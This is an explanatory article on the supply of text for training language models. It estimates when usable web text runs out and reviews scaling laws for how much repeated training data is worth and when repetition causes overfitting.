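Some of these totals may include repeated text, and Llama 4 also trained on images. Epoch AI's table also lists 150 trillion tokens for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but only 23 trillion for gpt-oss-20b, which was released on the same day. Both numbers seem to have been inferred from estimated compute, so the larger one is weak evidence that anyone has trained a model on that much text.

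The largest disclosed training set, Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens, is about a third of the estimated 100 trillion unique usable tokens and an eighth of the effective stock of 300 trillion. Training sets would reach the effective stock in mid-2027 if they grew 2.7-fold a year from Qwen3's size, or in the spring of 2028 if they doubled each year. However, DeepSeek-V4 used slightly less text than Qwen3 had a year earlier. Two models from different companies are too few to establish a trend, and DeepSeek has less compute than its American competitors, but open models give no sign that text will run out sooner than the 2024 forecast.

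Alibaba trained Qwen3 on about 36 trillion tokens, or more than 1,600 for each of its 22 billion active parameters. It used that much text mainly because the model has so few active parameters, not because of the size of the compute budget. A compute-optimal dense model trained with the same compute, about 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP, would need only 4 trillion tokens.

Grok 4's training run, the largest that Epoch AI lists, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If all of that had gone into pre-training a compute-optimal dense model, the model would have needed 41 trillion tokens. At Qwen3's ratio of tokens to active parameters, the same compute would have required 370 trillion, more than the entire effective stock of text. How soon text runs out therefore depends as much on this ratio in future models as on the supply.

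### Converting extra data into extra time

Many proposed remedies amount to multiplying the amount of effective data, and a simple rule converts such a multiplier into years. Suppose compute grows fourfold a year and the need for text grows as its square root. If the best training run needs D₀ tokens today, it will need D₀ × 2^t in t years. With a stock of S tokens, developers run out when these are equal:

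D₀ × 2^t = S, so t = log₂(S / D₀).

If a new source or method multiplies the effective stock by k, the date becomes log₂(kS / D₀), which is later by

log₂(k) years.

Doubling the effective data buys one year, and a tenfold increase buys 3.3. If compute grows g-fold a year instead of fourfold, the gain is 2 × ln(k) / ln(g) years:

| Multiplier k | Compute grows 2.5-fold a year | Fourfold | Fivefold |
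|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 years | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 3.5 years | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 5.0 years | 3.3 | 2.9 |
| 30 | 7.4 years | 4.9 | 4.2 |

The rule assumes that compute grows steadily, that all of it goes into pre-training, and that the ratio of tokens to parameters stays constant. With the exponents that Czech and colleagues collected, the need for tokens would grow between 1.8- and 2.1-fold a year instead of exactly doubling. The gain runs out sooner if a developer raises the ratio, and lasts longer if the developer lowers it or puts more of the compute into later training stages, which use little human text. Epoch AI estimates that the reasoning training of DeepSeek's R1 model started from only tens of millions of human-written tokens, from which the model generated trillions.

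The rule also assumes that the stock of text is constant. If the stock grew by 7 percent a year, the delay from each multiplier would be about 11 percent longer. Most importantly, the rule assumes that k is the same at every scale. A method that multiplies the effective amount of text by five for a small model may multiply it by less for a large one, in which case the rule overstates the delay.

When fresh text runs out, returns start to fall below the usual trend, but any flattening comes later because developers can keep enlarging their models. Using the refitted Chinchilla constants, Villalobos and colleagues calculate that larger models trained on a fixed 300 trillion tokens could gain as much as they would from another hundredfold increase in compute under compute-optimal scaling. Getting most of that gain would take 100 to 1,000 times the compute, enough for three to six more years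 of slowing progress.

### Private and paid-for text

A lot of human writing never reaches the public web. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that Facebook alone holds about 100 trillion tokens of posts and comments. They put all closed platforms at roughly one quadrillion tokens (1,000 trillion), and messaging apps at about the same. Their messaging estimate converts 5.66 words to 4.5 tokens, but their own ratio of 0.8 words per token gives about 7, so the true total for messages could be half as large again. If the indexed web also held one quadrillion tokens, towards the upper part of its range, adding closed platforms and messages would triple the stock. By the rule above, that would add 1.6 years, close to their own estimate of a year and a half.

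They doubt that developers will get even that. Training on private messages would be a serious breach of privacy and would risk lawsuits. Short social posts are probably worse training material than web pages, and competing companies control the platforms. One company might use its own users' text, but no single training run is likely to use the text from all the platforms.

Licensed books and journals are easier to obtain, but there are relatively few of them. The 2022 forecast estimated that curated text made up about half of a 10-trillion-token stock. Adding another 5 trillion tokens to the 100 trillion unique tokens on the web would increase the supply by 5 percent and delay exhaustion by less than a month. Licensing may still be worth the money if models learn things from this text that they can't learn from web pages.

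Developers could also pay people to write. Villalobos and colleagues give the example of 10 million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day, who would produce 70 trillion words a year. That is comparable to the amount of text Common Crawl already holds, and the wages would total hundreds of billions of dollars.

### Images, audio and video

Estimates of how much data other media could add vary widely. Villalobos and colleagues count an image, or a second of video, as equivalent to about 30 tokens of text. By that measure, images and video add 1,650 trillion tokens to the 510 trillion of the indexed web, which slightly more than quadruples the total and extends the supply by 2.1 years. In 2024 Epoch AI thought these media could plausibly triple the available data, which would extend the supply by 1.6 years. A year later, in *AI in 2030*, it suggested a factor of ten or more,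 which would extend it by at least 3.3 years.

The conversion from images to tokens is little more than a guess. Some image encoders use hundreds of tokens per image, while one earlier study put the information in an image at three tokens or more. The estimate of 30 tokens per image is the geometric mean of these extremes. If most of what a language model can learn from a video is in the speech, the estimate for video would fall tenfold, to 135 trillion tokens, because people speak at most 160 words a minute, or about 3 tokens a second.

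A token of video also does not necessarily lower the loss on text. Villalobos and colleagues cite evidence that training on an even mix of text and another medium can help with both, but nobody has shown that video can replace missing text one for one. People can, however, produce video far faster than text. A year of recording by every camera sensor manufactured in 2020 would produce about 1,000 times as much video as is now on the web, though almost nothing would happen in most of it.

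Model-generated text could be an even larger source, but its value depends less on its quantity than on whether it adds anything to the human text the models were trained on.

### Filters, restrictions and scarce languages

The stock of usable text can also shrink. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that 10 to 40 percent of text is usable, and the date of exhaustion shifts by two years between the ends of that range. If developers found that only the best 10 percent helped, rather than the 20 percent in the middle of the range, they would run out a year sooner. The usable share is also the most likely source of error in the central estimate, because there is no agreed measure of quality and the right cut-off may change with the size of the model.

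Access restrictions also reduce the supply of usable text. Developers who complied would run out about five months sooner if publishers put a quarter of it off limits, and a year sooner if publishers withdrew half. A ban on crawling does not delete existing copies, so it hurts newcomers more than companies that already hold large archives. The protected text is probably also better than average, in which case counting tokens understates the loss.

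In China, training text is already in short supply. Chinese accounts for 1.3 percent of web content, compared with 49 percent for English, according to *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026). The messaging service WeChat and the video platform Douyin do not share data with outside developers, and publishers have begun to prohibit AI training on their work. Based on the estimates above, the Chinese share is about 7 trillion tokens on the indexed web, of which perhaps 1.3 trillion are usable. A developer who wanted as much Chinese text as English would run out of Chinese text about five years before running out of English.

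These numbers are rough because surveys differ on each language's share of the web. In the surveys that Villalobos and colleagues compare, English's share ranges from 20 to 59 percent, and they suspect that both Google and Common Crawl underrepresent non-Western sites. But even if there were several times more Chinese text than estimated, it would be a small part of a training set like Qwen3's, so Chinese developers have to get most of their data from other languages.

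*Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* lists good code, mathematics and medicine among the specialised fields where data is already scarce. In June 2026 China's National Data Administration announced a plan to build validated training sets by 2028 for fields including manufacturing, energy, healthcare and finance. These sets could teach a model things it cannot learn from the public web, but they would need trillions of tokens to add much to the total supply.

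## How much a repeated token is worth

A developer who runs out of new text can train on the old text again. Under premise 3 this stops helping after some number of epochs, so its value depends on how many epochs help and by how much. Before 2023 there was little evidence on either point. Developers had trained most large language models for a single epoch, and some researchers advised against repeating text at all. *Scaling Laws For Data-Constrained Dense Retrieval* (2026) recounts that early experiments repeated only a small fraction of the training data and found that this could make a model worse. In one, repeating 0.1 percent of the data 100 times significantly damaged the model's performance. Galactica, a model trained mainly on scientific text, was trained on its whole corpus 4.25 times and kept improving. But its developers had no comparable model trained on fresh text, so they could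 not tell how much the repeats were worth.

In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues made that comparison and fitted the first systematic scaling law for repeated data. They trained more than 400 models with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, on up to 900 billion tokens and for up to 1,500 epochs. The text came from C4, a filtered collection of web pages. Each smaller training set was part of the larger ones, so runs with many and few epochs shared some text. Every epoch covered the entire training set in a new random order.

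"Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models" measured the value of repeated text by keeping model size and training tokens constant and varying how many of the tokens were unique. For example, a model with 8.7 billion parameters trained on 178 billion tokens in every run. In one run the tokens were all different, and in another they were 4 billion tokens repeated 44 times. To find the best use of extra compute, the paper instead held the unique text at 100 million, 400 million or 1.5 billion tokens and varied the model size and the number of epochs.

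### A value that decays with each epoch

The law assumes that every pass over the text is worth a fixed fraction less than the pass before. If that fraction is δ, the first pass over U unique tokens is worth U fresh tokens, the second (1 − δ) × U and the third (1 − δ)² × U. After R epochs, the effective data D' is

D' = U × [1 + (1 − δ) + (1 − δ)² + … + (1 − δ)^(R−1)].

With unlimited epochs, this sum approaches U / δ. Defining k = (1 − δ) / δ turns the limit into U × (1 + k), and the terms after the first add up to k × (1 − (1 − δ)^(R−1)). When δ is small, (1 − δ)^(R−1) is close to e^(−(R−1)/k), which gives the published formula:

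D' = U × [1 + k × (1 − e^(−(R−1)/k))].

Muennighoff and colleagues estimated k at 15.4, so each pass is worth about 6 percent less than the one before.

With only a few epochs, R − 1 is much smaller than k. Because e^(−x) ≈ 1 − x for small x, D' is then close to U × R, so repeated tokens count almost as much as fresh ones. With many epochs, the exponential approaches zero and D' levels off at U × (1 + k), about 16 times the unique text. In between, an additional repeated token is worth e^(−(R−1)/k) of a fresh one, and this value halves roughly every ten epochs.

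The law treats excess parameters in the same way, on the grounds that a very large model cannot learn much more from a small corpus than a medium-sized one. Let N_U be the compute-optimal model size for one pass over U tokens, about one parameter for every 20 tokens. A model larger than this has an effective size of

N' = N_U × [1 + m × (1 − e^(−(N/N_U − 1)/m))],

with m estimated at 5.3. However many parameters it has, its effective size cannot exceed 6.3 times N_U. The two effective quantities then replace N and D in the Chinchilla law.

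Under this law, a fixed corpus still sets a floor on the loss, but repetition lowers that floor. With the published constants and 15 trillion unique tokens, the predicted loss is 0.067 nats above E after a compute-optimal single pass and 0.030 nats above E with unlimited parameters and epochs.

### Repeating 15 trillion tokens

The table applies the formula to a corpus of 15 trillion unique tokens, about the size of Llama 3's, with k rounded to 15. The last column converts the increase in effective data into years using the log₂ rule, assuming compute grows fourfold a year.

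| Epochs | Tokens processed (trillions) | Effective data (trillions) | Average value of a repeated token | Time gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 60 | 56 | 0.91 | 1.9 years |
| 16 | 240 | 157 | 0.63 | 3.4 years |
| 44 | 660 | 227 | 0.33 | 3.9 years |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 240 | 0 | 4.0 years |

The first three repeats gain almost two years, while going from 16 epochs to an unlimited number gains only another seven months. Every token processed also uses compute, so at 16 epochs a third of the compute used on text brings no benefit.

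The 2028 forecast by Villalobos and colleagues already includes part of these gains. They assumed a roughly threefold gain, which takes just over three epochs under the formula, and a maximum of fivefold, which takes fewer than six.

The table also leaves out the discount on parameters. A compute-optimal model for 60 trillion fresh tokens would have about 3.1 trillion parameters. If those tokens are instead 15 trillion repeated four times, the model has only 2.5 trillion effective parameters under the law. At 16 epochs, a model with 12 trillion parameters has 4.6 trillion effective ones. A developer who enlarges the model while repeating the text therefore falls behind the usual trend sooner than the effective data alone would suggest.

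All of this is a long extrapolation, since 15 trillion tokens is 84 times the largest amount of unique text in the experiments.

### Results after four, 14 and 44 epochs

The study's best-known result is that training for up to four epochs on the same text is almost as good as training on fresh text. After four epochs on 44 billion unique tokens, the 8.7-billion-parameter model had a loss only 0.5 percent higher than after one epoch on 178 billion. That is about 0.011 nats, or 3 percent of the loss above E, by the study's constants. The fitted law predicts an increase of 0.015 nats, most of it from the discount on parameters, because the model is almost four times the compute-optimal size for 44 billion tokens.

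Muennighoff and colleagues also tested the models on 19 language tasks, scored so that random guessing earns 0 and a perfect result earns 100. The average scores after training on C4 were as follows.

| Epochs | 2.8 billion parameters | 4.2 billion | 8.7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.9 | 22.1 | 26.2 |
| 2 | 20.4 | 22.3 | 26.3 |
| 4 | 20.6 | 22.8 | 26.8 |
| 7 | 19.7 | 21.6 | 23.5 |
| 14 | 19.2 | 20.6 | 22.4 |
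| 44 | 14.1 | 15.2 | 18.3 |

Up to four epochs, the differences are within the noise. For the two smaller sizes, each score is an average over five models trained with different random seeds, and the standard error was as high as 1.7 points. A small drop in performance could easily go undetected with this much noise. On OSCAR, a less carefully filtered web collection, the smallest model's average score fell from 19.4 after one epoch to 18.2 after four, a drop nearly twice its standard error.

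The study also concludes that repetition brings worthwhile gains up to about 16 epochs, after which returns fade quickly. That number is k plus one, so it comes from the fitted curve and not from a sudden change in the results. The runs with constant compute went from 14 epochs straight to 44, with none in between. Under the formula, a repeated token is worth 37 percent of a fresh one after 16 epochs and 6 percent after 44.

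Small models trained on small corpora kept improving for more epochs. Muennighoff and colleagues trained a model with 146 million parameters on 100 million unique tokens, and it reached its lowest loss after 59 epochs, whether or not they had first removed duplicated passages. At their batch size, one pass over that text updates the weights only about 190 times, so the model had barely begun to learn from it after the first epoch.

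### How well the experiments determine k

The ceiling on effective data is much less certain than the value of the first few repeats. Muennighoff and colleagues fitted several versions of the law to the same 182 runs. One discounts repeated tokens but not parameters. Another discounts both but uses the exact geometric sum instead of the exponential approximation.

| Version of the law | k | Variation in loss explained | D' / U at 4 epochs | D' / U at 16 epochs | Ceiling of D' / U |
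|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discount on tokens only | 2.9 | 74% | 2.9 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Both discounts, exponential (published) | 15.4 | 78% | 3.7 | 10.6 | 16.4 |
| Both discounts, exact sum | 95 | 81% | 3.9 | 14.8 | 96 |

They preferred the exponential version because it is easier to interpret, although the exact sum fits slightly better. Four epochs gain 1.5 to 2 years under all three versions, but the ceiling ranges from 2 to 6.6 years.

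The estimates differ so much because the runs do not separate the two discounts well. When the unique text shrinks and the model stays the same size, the number of epochs and the excess of parameters both rise, so the fit can attribute a higher loss to either. The exact sum attributes most of it to excess parameters, which makes repeated text appear to keep its value over many repetitions.

Estimates from other experiments vary too. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) estimated k at about 8 from their own runs and 24 from the 2023 runs. *When Data Is Scarce* (2026) reports 4.4 for dense models.

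### More epochs or more parameters

Repeated tokens lose their value more slowly than excess parameters because k is larger than m. Suppose a developer has trained for six epochs with a model six times the optimal size for a single pass over the data. The published constants imply that one more repeated token is then worth 72 percent of a fresh one, but one more parameter is worth only 39 percent of its usual value. A 1 percent increase in tokens or parameters takes the same compute. Muennighoff and colleagues therefore advise increasing both, but epochs somewhat faster than parameters.

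By this reasoning, Galactica was too large. It had 120 billion parameters and was trained on 106 billion unique tokens. The law's optimum for the same compute is about 40 billion parameters and nearly 13 epochs. Galactica's developers stopped training because the held-out loss rose slightly at the start of the fifth epoch. Muennighoff and colleagues saw similar but temporary rises in their largest models.

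They tested the advice directly with 25 billion unique tokens and 9.3 × 10^21 FLOP. Under the Chinchilla law, which counts repeated tokens as new ones, the best choice was 8.7 billion parameters and about seven epochs. Under their own law, it was 6.3 billion parameters and 9.7 epochs. The smaller model reached a lower loss and scored 25.9 on the language tasks, compared with 23.5 for the larger one. However, 1.5 of those 2.4 points come from a single task with 56 questions, on which the larger model did far worse than chance.

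This is one pair of models, and the advice depends on the estimates of k and m, which the runs determine poorly. The other constants in the study's law came from Hoffmann and colleagues' C4 runs, not from a fit to the study's own runs. When Lovelace and colleagues refitted those constants to the 2023 runs, the advice reversed, favouring larger models and fewer epochs.

### Why the first repeats are worth so much

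The 2023 law assumes that the value of repeats decays, but does not derive the decay from how models learn. Yan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More*, derive it for linear regression, in which a model learns to predict a number as a weighted sum of its inputs. In their basic case the training examples contain random noise, and the learning rate is constant and well chosen. After R passes over U examples, the excess error is approximately

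a × log(R × U) / (R × U) + b / U,

where a and b depend on the problem. The first term exists because training takes a limited number of noisy steps. Every further step reduces it, whether the example is old or new. The second term comes from the noise in the particular examples collected, which only a larger collection can average out.

While the first term dominates, a repeated example is worth as much as a fresh one. Once R is well above log U, the second term dominates and further epochs barely reduce the error. Matching the remaining error in a single pass would take about (a / b) × U × log U fresh examples, so each example in the dataset is worth at most about (a / b) × log U fresh ones. This ceiling rises with the size of the dataset, whereas in the 2023 law it is about 16 for every dataset.

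Yan and colleagues also analyse a case closer to language, in which a few features are common and most are rare. Each time a feature appears in training, the model moves that feature's weight part of the way towards the correct value. Repeating the data lets the model finish learning the rare features in the dataset, but it can't learn features that never occur there. In this case the ceiling rises faster, as a power of the dataset's size. *Improved Scaling Laws in Linear Regression via Data Reuse* (2025) likewise finds that, under some conditions, error falls faster with the number of examples when a model is trained for several passes than when it is trained for one.

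To see whether language models behave this way, Yan and colleagues trained a model with 300 million parameters for 100 epochs on five amounts of web text, from 200 million to 2 billion tokens. Up to about five epochs, effective data grew nearly in proportion to the number of epochs, in line with the 2023 result. They then looked for the epoch at which the effective data had fallen to 75 percent of the tokens processed. It came later for larger datasets, and they fitted it with

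R = 0.80 × log U + 5.21,

with U in billions of tokens. Using natural logarithms, that is about four epochs for 200 million tokens and six for 2 billion. The 2023 law puts this point at about 11 epochs for any amount of text, so it overestimates the value of repetition in these experiments. For 15 trillion tokens, the fitted line gives about 13 epochs, but that is 7,500 times the largest dataset they repeated.

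The logarithm in the theory also depends on the assumption of a constant learning rate. Developers usually lower the rate during training, which makes a single pass more efficient, so repetition adds less. Yan and colleagues show that for one such schedule the ceiling no longer grows with the size of the dataset, although it can still be well above one.

### Runs that the law leaves out

Neither D' nor N' can fall as a developer adds epochs or parameters, so the 2023 law never predicts a rising loss. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* calls this a flaw, because held-out loss does rise in practice. Muennighoff and colleagues had seen it rise when they used too many epochs or too many parameters, and they removed most of those runs before fitting the law.

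They thought such a rise was easy to avoid and expected better-chosen settings to prevent it altogether. They had kept most training settings the same throughout, and noted that the returns from extra epochs might depend heavily on those settings.

Removing the overfitted runs was difficult. For some amounts of text, the researchers had trained only one model, so they could not tell whether its loss had already passed its lowest point. In some runs on 100 million tokens, the loss rose at around 200 epochs and later fell again. Any overfitted runs left in the fit would make repeated text look less valuable than it is when a developer stops training in time.

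They also tried a formula that lets the loss rise by shrinking the exponents α and β as epochs and excess parameters accumulate. When fitted to 296 runs, including the overfitted ones, it described the harm from excess parameters but predicted that the returns from repetition would fade much more slowly than they did. They kept the original law, although it greatly underestimates the final loss of models trained for 44 epochs, whose loss began to rise partway through training.

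## When repetition raises loss, and how model size matters

The runs that Muennighoff and colleagues left out of their fit suggest a stronger version of premise 3, in which further epochs make a model worse. Several studies from 2026 measure when this happens, which depends on how large the model is relative to its training text.

### How repeated text leads to overfitting

Any passage contains patterns common across the language and details found only in that passage, such as a misprint or an odd turn of phrase. Each training step adjusts the model towards both. As long as every passage is new, the adjustments towards common patterns add up, while those towards one-off details mostly cancel out. When the model trains on the same passages again, the adjustments towards their details add up too.

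Suppose each of n passages pushes a parameter by the right amount s plus a random error of typical size σ. The right amounts add up to n × s and the errors to about √n × σ. The relative error is σ / (s × √n), which shrinks as n grows. If the model sees every passage R times, both sums grow R-fold and the relative error stays the same. Repetition brings the model closer to what its sample of text implies, but does not make the sample more representative.

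*Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) derives the same effect for a linear regression that uses only some of the inputs that determine the answer. The sum of the errors from r different examples has a variance proportional to r, while the sum from r copies of one example has a variance proportional to r².

Extra passes help at first because a single pass leaves the model with many patterns still to learn that are common across texts. After several passes, the model can improve on its training text mostly by memorizing details specific to that text. A larger model reaches this point sooner because it learns faster from each passage and can store more details.

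Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, trained models on 3.2 billion tokens, either all different or made up of 100 million tokens repeated 32 times. Repetition multiplied the held-out loss by 1.4 for a model with 31 million parameters and by 3.8 for one with 472 million. The larger model was overfitting, not suffering a breakdown in training, because its loss on the training text was still falling.

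### A penalty for extra epochs

Lovelace and colleagues added this damage to the Chinchilla law. They trained models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens of web text, for up to 16 epochs, and recorded the loss at the end of each run instead of at its lowest point. They fitted the Chinchilla law to the single-epoch runs and used it to predict the longer runs as if every repeated token were new. The amount by which the actual loss exceeded the prediction was the cost of repetition. Their simplest formula for it adds one term to the law:

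L = E + A / N^α + B / (U × R)^β + P × (R − 1) × N / U

Repeated tokens count in full in the data term, where they lower the loss, and again in the penalty, where they raise it. The penalty grows with the number of extra epochs and with the number of parameters per unique token. For a given model and corpus, the loss is lowest where the two effects balance. Setting the derivative with respect to R to zero gives

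R^(1+β) = β × B × U^(1−β) / (P × N).

The fitted value of P was 0.023. With this value and the other fitted constants, the best number of epochs on 200 million unique tokens is about eight for a 250-million-parameter model and about three for a 1-billion-parameter model.

This formula accounted for 95 percent of the variation in loss among the repeated runs, compared with 58 percent for the 2023 law. A version with four constants accounted for 99 percent. Its penalty grows as (R − 1)^1.68 and N^1.35, so each extra epoch adds a larger penalty than the one before. The runs published in 2023 only partly support these results. Both penalty formulas fitted those runs better than the 2023 law did, but the fitted penalty grew almost in proportion to the number of extra epochs and more slowly than model size.

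The penalty changes how a developer should spend a large compute budget. With fixed text, the budget sets the product N × R, because C = 6 × N × U × R. At equal compute, the larger model always has the smaller penalty. For example, if N × R is 4 billion, the penalty is proportional to 3 × 1 billion for a model with 1 billion parameters trained for four epochs, 1 × 2 billion for one with 2 billion parameters trained for two epochs, and zero for one with 4 billion parameters trained for a single epoch.

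At low budgets this hardly matters, because the penalty is small and the model still has a lot to learn from further passes. As compute grows, the potential penalty grows too, while the data term can only shrink towards zero. Beyond some budget, the developer should therefore enlarge the model and reduce the number of epochs. The four-constant version, which Lovelace and colleagues used for their recommendations, strengthens this advice because its penalty rises faster with epochs than with model size. Under the 2023 law, the returns from repetition fade, but the best number of epochs never falls as compute grows.

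They tested the advice by training the model that each law recommended. The table gives the results for 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10^19 FLOP. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better.

| Law followed | Parameters | Epochs | Perplexity | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, repeats counted as new | 700 million | 10 | 20.44 | 3.02 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 950 million | 7 | 19.34 | 2.96 |
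| Chinchilla plus penalty | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.73 | 2.88 |

The penalty law also did best in the other two comparisons, though in one it beat the 2023 law by only 0.01 nats.

### Why the 2023 study gave the opposite advice

The 2023 advice to add epochs somewhat faster than parameters relied on constants borrowed from Hoffmann and colleagues. Lovelace and colleagues refitted those constants, which reversed the advice. The borrowed constants also came from runs on C4, but with different processing and a different tokenizer. They explain only 71 percent of the variation among the 29 single-epoch runs of 2023, while constants fitted to those runs explain 99 percent. Repetition cannot explain the poor fit, because single-epoch runs don't repeat data.

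With the borrowed constants, the discount on excess parameters partly made up for a poor baseline. When Lovelace and colleagues corrected the baseline, the constant m, which sets how many excess parameters remain useful, rose from 5.3 to about 3,300. At that value the discount practically disappears, so the law no longer gives a reason to prefer smaller models.

This reanalysis explains the advice drawn from the fit, but not the direct test in which a 6.3-billion-parameter model trained for 9.7 epochs did better than an 8.7-billion-parameter model trained for seven. However, that test provides little evidence about the penalty, because the simple formula gives both models almost the same one. On 25 billion unique tokens, (R − 1) × N / U is 2.2 for the smaller model and 2.1 for the larger one.

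### Weight decay reduces the penalty

P depends on the training method. Lovelace and colleagues repeated their experiments with only one change, stronger weight decay, which limits how closely a model can fit peculiar details.

| Weight decay | P | Fitted E (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (usual) | 0.0231 | 1.84 |
| 0.5 | 0.0129 | 1.91 |
| 1.0 | 0.0071 | 2.05 |
| 3.0 | 0.0008 | 2.79 |

Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 cut P by about 70 percent. It also raised the loss of single-epoch models at every compute budget, so it helps only when a developer repeats text heavily. The fitted law predicts lower loss with a weight decay of 1.0 than with 0.5 from about 10^18 FLOP on 100 million unique tokens, but only from 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP on 400 million. E is supposed to be a property of the language, so its rise is another sign that fitted values of E partly reflect how the models were trained.

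For 250 million unique tokens, Lovelace and colleagues trained the models their law recommended under each setting.

| Compute (FLOP) | Weight decay 0.1 | Perplexity | Weight decay 1.0 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^18 | 350 million parameters, 6 epochs | 23.38 | 350 million, 6 epochs | 22.93 |
| 5 × 10^18 | 700 million, 5 epochs | 22.91 | 550 million, 6 epochs | 21.66 |
| 1 × 10^19 | 3 billion, 2 epochs | 23.13 | 1 billion, 6 epochs | 20.34 |

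With the usual weight decay, doubling the compute from 5 × 10^18 to 10^19 FLOP made the model slightly worse, even though the compute was allocated according to the scaling law. With stronger weight decay, the same increase clearly improved the model. The compute budget at which gains end on a fixed corpus therefore depends heavily on weight decay, which can be changed without adding compute. Kim and colleagues tuned it for each model and saw no upturn in loss within the range they tested.

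### Two ways to judge a repeated token

Comparing a model trained for several epochs with one trained once on the same text shows whether repetition was worth the extra compute. Comparing it with a model trained on the same total number of tokens, all of them new, shows how much the shortage of text raised loss. Repetition can lower loss in the first comparison and raise it in the second, so "repetition hurts" is ambiguous without a stated baseline.

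Chai and Xiong made both comparisons for five model sizes from 23 to 361 million parameters, with 5 to 300 training tokens per parameter and up to 16 epochs. They read the effective data of each repeated run, U_eq, from measured single-epoch losses. The average value of a repeated token is then

(U_eq − U) / (D − U).

In a separate example, a 59-million-parameter model trained for two epochs on 25 billion tokens did as well as a model trained once on about 46.2 billion. The second pass was therefore worth about 21.2 billion fresh tokens, or 0.85 fresh tokens per repeated token. This ratio is uncertain because the loss curve is nearly flat at that point, so an error of 0.2 percent in the loss could move the ratio anywhere between 0.63 and 1.12.

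Across the five model sizes, tokens in a second epoch were worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a fresh token. After eight epochs, the average repeated token was worth about 0.65 at 300 training tokens per parameter, but nothing or less at five. Chai and Xiong define the critical epoch count as the point at which the average falls to one half, and fit it with

R_c ≈ 2.7 × (D / N)^0.24.

In the measured runs, repetition began to raise loss at four to five epochs with up to 20 tokens per parameter, and at 10 to 12 epochs with 300. Model size hardly changed these numbers. The 2023 law predicts about 25 epochs for every run, so it predicts much less harm from heavy repetition.

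Of 80 repeated runs that could be compared with a single epoch on the same unique text, 21 ended with a higher loss, so some repeated tokens had a negative value. No effective-data formula can reproduce this increase in loss.

### Extra epochs and parameters per unique token

For the cost relative to fresh text, Chai and Xiong arrive at nearly the same quantity as Lovelace and colleagues:

z = (R − 1) × N / U, with an excess loss of about 0.020 × z^1.07.

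N includes the embedding parameters. The excess loss is in bits per byte, which does not depend on the tokenizer. At four bytes per token, 0.01 bits per byte is about 0.03 nats per token. The formula explained 96 percent of the variation (on a logarithmic scale) among the runs with a measurable excess, with no further dependence on model size.

For the largest four-epoch run of 2023, z is about 0.6, and the formula predicts an excess of 0.012 bits per byte, or about 0.03 nats per token. The measured difference was only 0.011 nats. Chai and Xiong trained without weight decay, which may be why repetition raised their models' loss more.

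They also calculated the best way to use compute on a fixed corpus. Model size and the number of epochs should at first each grow roughly as the square root of compute. On 500 million unique tokens, the predicted loss is lowest for a model with 164 million parameters trained for 5.3 epochs, which takes 2.6 × 10^18 FLOP. Beyond that point, more compute raises the loss within the range of models they trained.

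With the usual weight decay, Lovelace and colleagues still saw gains on 500 million tokens at 2 × 10^19 FLOP, about eight times as much compute. They used a 2.2-billion-parameter model, far larger than any in Chai and Xiong's grid. At 3 × 10^19 FLOP, their law gave 5 billion parameters and two epochs, and perplexity rose from 17.73 to 18.16. The compute at which gains ended differs between the two studies, but in both, gains ended at a finite budget unless weight decay was stronger than usual.

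Chai and Xiong find that repeated tokens are worth more when a model trains on more tokens per parameter, but Qin and colleagues found that they are worth less. Qin and colleagues inferred the values from a fitted law, while Chai and Xiong read them from measured single-epoch curves. When Chai and Xiong used a fitted law instead, their trend disappeared, which suggests that the method affects the result. Another difference is that Qin and colleagues tuned weight decay for each run.

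### When larger models tolerate less repetition

A larger model has a higher z than a smaller one trained on the same text. If the text grows in proportion to the model, z stays about the same. Chai and Xiong tested both cases.

In the first, they trained eight models on the same 1 billion unique tokens. The table shows the five whose loss began to rise within 32 epochs. The last two columns give the change in loss relative to a single epoch, in bits per byte.

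| Parameters | Best number of epochs | Change after 4 epochs | Change after 32 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 127 million | 15.3 | −0.074 | −0.087 |
| 252 million | 7.9 | −0.077 | −0.056 |
| 511 million | 5.8 | −0.101 | −0.009 |
| 1 billion | 4.1 | −0.091 | +0.191 |
| 2 billion | 3.6 | −0.090 | +0.496 |

Four epochs helped every model. After 32 epochs, the smallest model in the table was still much better than after one, while the largest was far worse. Three even smaller models, with 14 to 59 million parameters, showed no clear rise in loss after 64 epochs.

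In the second case, each model received 2.5 unique tokens per parameter. The best number of epochs on general web text stayed between 3.7 and 4.4 for models from 23 million to 1.2 billion parameters. On code from GitHub, it fell from 3.1 to 2.5. A developer who enlarges a model therefore has to cut the number of epochs substantially only if the amount of text does not grow with the model, as in the argument that gains could stall.

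This distinction reconciles two results from 2023 that seemed to conflict. Xue and colleagues found that repeated text hurt larger models more, while Muennighoff and colleagues found that training for four epochs was almost as good as using fresh text. Xue and colleagues gave models of different sizes the same text, so z rose with model size. The four-epoch result comes from models with about 20 training tokens per parameter, where z is about 0.6, and doesn't necessarily apply at other ratios of text to parameters. If a developer trained a model ten times as large on the same text for four epochs, z would be 6 and the predicted excess loss would rise from 0.012 to 0.14 bits per byte.

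### Repeating only part of the text

Developers rarely repeat a whole corpus evenly. Web collections contain copies that filters miss, and developers deliberately repeat their best sources. In 2022, Hernandez and colleagues trained models on data in which 10 percent of the tokens came from a small repeated subset and the rest were unique. Held-out loss was worst at an intermediate number of repeats. The repetition disproportionately harmed the models' ability to copy and their induction heads, parts of the network that continue a pattern from earlier in the context.

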